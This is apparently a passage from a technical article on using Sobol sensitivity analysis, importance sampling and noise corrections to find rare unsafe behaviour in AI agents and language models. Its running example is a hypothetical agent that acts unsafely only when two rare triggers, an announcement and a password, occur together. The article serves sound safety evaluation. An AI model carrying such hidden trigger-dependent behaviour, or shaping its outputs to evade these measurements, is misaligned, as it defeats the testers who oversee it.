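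variance of P(failure | feature *i*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

For the agent, we could count a scenario as a failure if the probability of the unsafe action exceeds 50%. The indicator is then AB. Time pressure gets an index of zero because the threshold removes its common but small effect, while the announcement and the password each get a total index of 0.99, even though both are still rare. *Efficient variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2024) warns that ordinary variance-based indices can misjudge which inputs matter for failure, especially when there are several separate failure regions. For an agent, these regions would be unrelated dangerous combinations of inputs.

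Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this approach target sensitivity analysis. They distinguish it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which measures the influence of the inputs within the critical cases only. The two analyses give very different results for the agent. A and B are present in every failure, so they explain none of the differences between failures. Only time pressure varies among the failures, raising the probability from 82% to 88%, so a conditional analysis attributes all the variation to it. A safety team should run the target analysis first, because the conditional analysis can't identify which inputs lead to failure.

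### Why the total indices crowd together

The failure indicator's indices become harder to interpret as failures become rarer. The announcement's total index is 0.99, but its first-order index is 0.01. The first-order index is low because learning that the announcement is present raises the chance of a failure from 0.01% to only 1%, which removes almost none of the uncertainty.

This happens even when the underlying quantity has no interactions. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) tested a weighted sum of four independent normal inputs, counting it as a failure when the sum exceeded a threshold. Failures occurred 1.4% of the time.

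| Weight of the input | Share of the sum's variance | First-order failure index | Total failure index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An input that causes 2% of the variation in the sum has a total Sobol index of 0.20 for failure. In a more complicated test with a failure probability of 0.6%, the three inputs had first-order indices of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.07 and total indices of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93. Lemaître and colleagues call these indices "non-discriminant".

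*Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2021) derives the pattern exactly for sums of normal inputs. At a failure probability of one in 100,000, an input that causes 90% of the sum's variance has a first-order index of 0.31 and a total index of almost 1. If there is only one other input, its total index must be 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, although it causes just 10% of the variance. This happens because most failures lie just past the threshold, where even the dominant input is usually not large enough to cause failure without some contribution from the others.

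For such sums, both indices still rank the inputs correctly, and an irrelevant input still has a total index of zero. But the investigator can no longer tell how much more one input matters than another. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) gives an extreme example, a system that fails only if both of its components fail. In that system, an input's first-order index can fall to about zero while its total index approaches 1.

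Shapley effects for the failure indicator avoid the crowding, but they give A and B half each, which doesn't show that the two act together. Lemaître and colleagues propose an alternative that seems more useful for safety work, an index that measures how the failure probability would change if one input's distribution shifted. If the announcement appeared in 2% of scenarios instead of 1%, the agent's failure probability would double, while making time pressure more common would leave it unchanged. Unlike Sobol indices, this index has a sign, so it can show that a ban that works lowers the failure probability as it becomes more common. It needs no new runs, because the investigator can reweight the old ones.

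### Producing failures on purpose

Ordinary estimates of failure indices need very large samples. Papaioannou and Straub used 100 million samples to check their formulas on a steel frame that fails about five times in 10,000. With four inputs, that means 600 million evaluations, which is feasible for a short formula but not for an agent.

Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, start from a collection of failures instead and use Bayes' rule:

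P(failure | A) = P(A | failure) × P(failure) / P(A).

The announcement is present in every failure but in only 1% of scenarios, so the probability of failure given the announcement is 1 × 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. Time pressure is present in half the failures and half of all scenarios, so it has no influence on its own. A log of incidents, together with the failure rate and the frequency of each feature, would therefore give first-order indices without running the model again. Total indices are harder, and Ehre and colleagues say that this approach can estimate them only when there are few inputs. Comparing the frequencies of single features also misses behaviour like XOR, where each feature can be just as common among failures as elsewhere.

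With importance sampling, the investigator deliberately makes the failures more frequent. The investigator includes A and B independently in half the scenarios each, then weights each scenario by its natural probability divided by its probability in the experiment. In 1,000 scenarios, A and B occur together about 250 times instead of 0.1 times, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004. The estimated failure probability has a relative error of about 5%. Ordinary sampling would need over three million scenarios to achieve the same accuracy.

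But the investigator must suspect A and B beforehand. Subset simulation, which Raguet and Marrel mention among the methods for rare failures, searches in stages, each time keeping the scenarios that come closest to failure and generating variations of them. This works if the score rises as scenarios get closer to failure. It doesn't work for the agent, because the announcement alone leaves the probability at 2%, and the early stages would select scenarios with time pressure. A score that records partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the agent completed, would help the search identify scenarios closer to failure.

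### Rare answers to a single prompt

Harmful behaviour can also be rare among the answers to one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples. If a feature raises the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, an investigator who samples 20 answers with the feature and 20 without will almost always see no harmful answers and record an elementary effect of zero.

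The same paper applies importance sampling to the answers, drawing them from a less safe "proposal" model and reweighting them to estimate the original model's rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a proposal model made by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations and so requires access to them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. Its method periodically shifts sampling effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, and needs no extra training. The investigator could use any of these estimated rates as the behaviour score, preferably on a logarithmic scale, since the rates can differ by factors of ten or more.

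### Noise that looks like influence

Randomness distorts the results even when the behaviour is common. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and a feature has no effect on that rate. An estimate of the rate from 20 answers has variance 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105. An elementary effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its variance is 0.021 and its standard deviation is 0.145. The irrelevant feature therefore has a σ of about 0.145, which looks like an interaction, and a μ* of about 0.12, twice the true μ* of time pressure for the agent. Only μ stays near zero, because positive and negative errors cancel.

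Total indices have the same problem. The table shows the total indices an investigator would get for the agent on average if each fact is present half the time and new answers are sampled for every row.

| Answers per scenario | Irrelevant feature | Time pressure | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 0.66 |
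| Exact probability | 0 | 0.007 | 0.66 |

With 20 answers, a feature with no effect appears almost four times as influential as time pressure really is. Time pressure has a total index of 0.034 but a first-order index of 0.007, so an investigator would wrongly conclude that it acts mostly through interactions.

### Deriving the correction

Each measured score is the true probability plus an error that averages zero. *V* is the variance of the true probabilities, and *n* is the average variance of the errors. For the agent, *n* is 0.0666 divided by the number of answers.

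The two rows that Jansen's formula for the total index compares have independent errors, so half their average squared difference grows by *n*. The total variance also grows by *n*. Therefore

measured total index = (true total index × *V* + *n*) / (*V* + *n*),

measured first-order index = true first-order index × *V* / (*V* + *n*).

For an irrelevant feature, the measured total index is *D* = *n*/(*V* + *n*), or 0.00333/0.1242 = 0.027 with 20 answers. Solving for the true values gives

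true total index = (measured total index − *D*) / (1 − *D*),

true first-order index = measured first-order index / (1 − *D*).

Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, reach the same formulas and estimate *D* by adding a dummy input that the model ignores. For time pressure, this gives (0.034 − 0.027)/0.973 ≈ 0.007, which is correct. They write that noise inflates both kinds of index, but by their own formula it lowers first-order indices. They also assume that the noise doesn't depend on the inputs. This is false for a rate, because estimates are noisier when the probability is near 50% than when it is near 2%. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, only that errors average zero in every scenario and are independent between runs.

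For yes-or-no answers, a dummy input is unnecessary. If a share *m* of *K* answers shows the behaviour, *m*(1 − *m*)/(*K* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the error variance, and its average over the scenarios estimates *n*. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) corrects a simulation of infections this way, subtracting the estimated noise from the variance before computing Sobol indices. In Morris screening, the investigator can subtract 2*n* from σ². μ* has no equally simple correction, because taking absolute values mixes the error with the effect.

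### More answers, more scenarios or token probabilities?

Taking more answers per scenario reduces the bias, but inefficiently. For the agent, it takes 74 answers per scenario to bring an irrelevant feature's measured index below time pressure's true index of 0.007. Zhang and Chen (2026) analyse the general problem of estimating a variance from averages in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*. Without a correction, making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many runs, even with the best split between new inputs and repeats. Estimators based on covariances need only about 100 times as many.

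The covariance idea also suggests an alternative to subtraction. The investigator divides the 20 answers for each row into two sets of ten, measures the feature's effect in each set, and multiplies the two results instead of squaring one. The errors in the two sets are independent, so the products average to zero for an irrelevant feature.

Any correction removes the bias but leaves the scatter, and Kotlyarov and Prikhodko found that their corrected estimates varied more than the uncorrected ones. With a fixed budget, the investigator must choose between more scenarios and more answers per scenario, a trade-off that *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022) treats formally. Large effects are easier to measure with more scenarios, while small effects are easier to measure with more answers per scenario. For the agent, 512 rows with 20 answers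 each give the announcement's corrected total index a standard error of roughly 0.05. Using 5,120 rows with two answers each takes the same number of runs and lowers this error to about 0.02, but it raises the error for time pressure from about 0.003 to 0.008, which is more than the index itself.

Token probabilities avoid the problem when they are available, because one run gives the exact probability of a particular next word. They suit multiple-choice answers but not an agent's actions, and they work less well for refusals, which can begin in many ways or come halfway through an answer. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) reviews another option, treating the random seed as one more input. With a single answer per scenario, the seed's total index for the agent would be 0.36. This is a fair description of how unpredictable the agent is, but it doesn't make the other indices more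 precise.

The problem is worst when the behaviour is rare and the answers are also random. If A and B each occur 1% of the time and each scenario gets 20 answers, the noise variance is more than twice the true variance. An irrelevant feature then has a measured total index of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for the announcement, so the correction has to recover the announcement's influence from a small difference between two noisy numbers. Including each fact half the time and reweighting the results afterwards avoids most of this problem, because A and B then appear together in a quarter of the scenarios and their combined effect is far larger than the noise.
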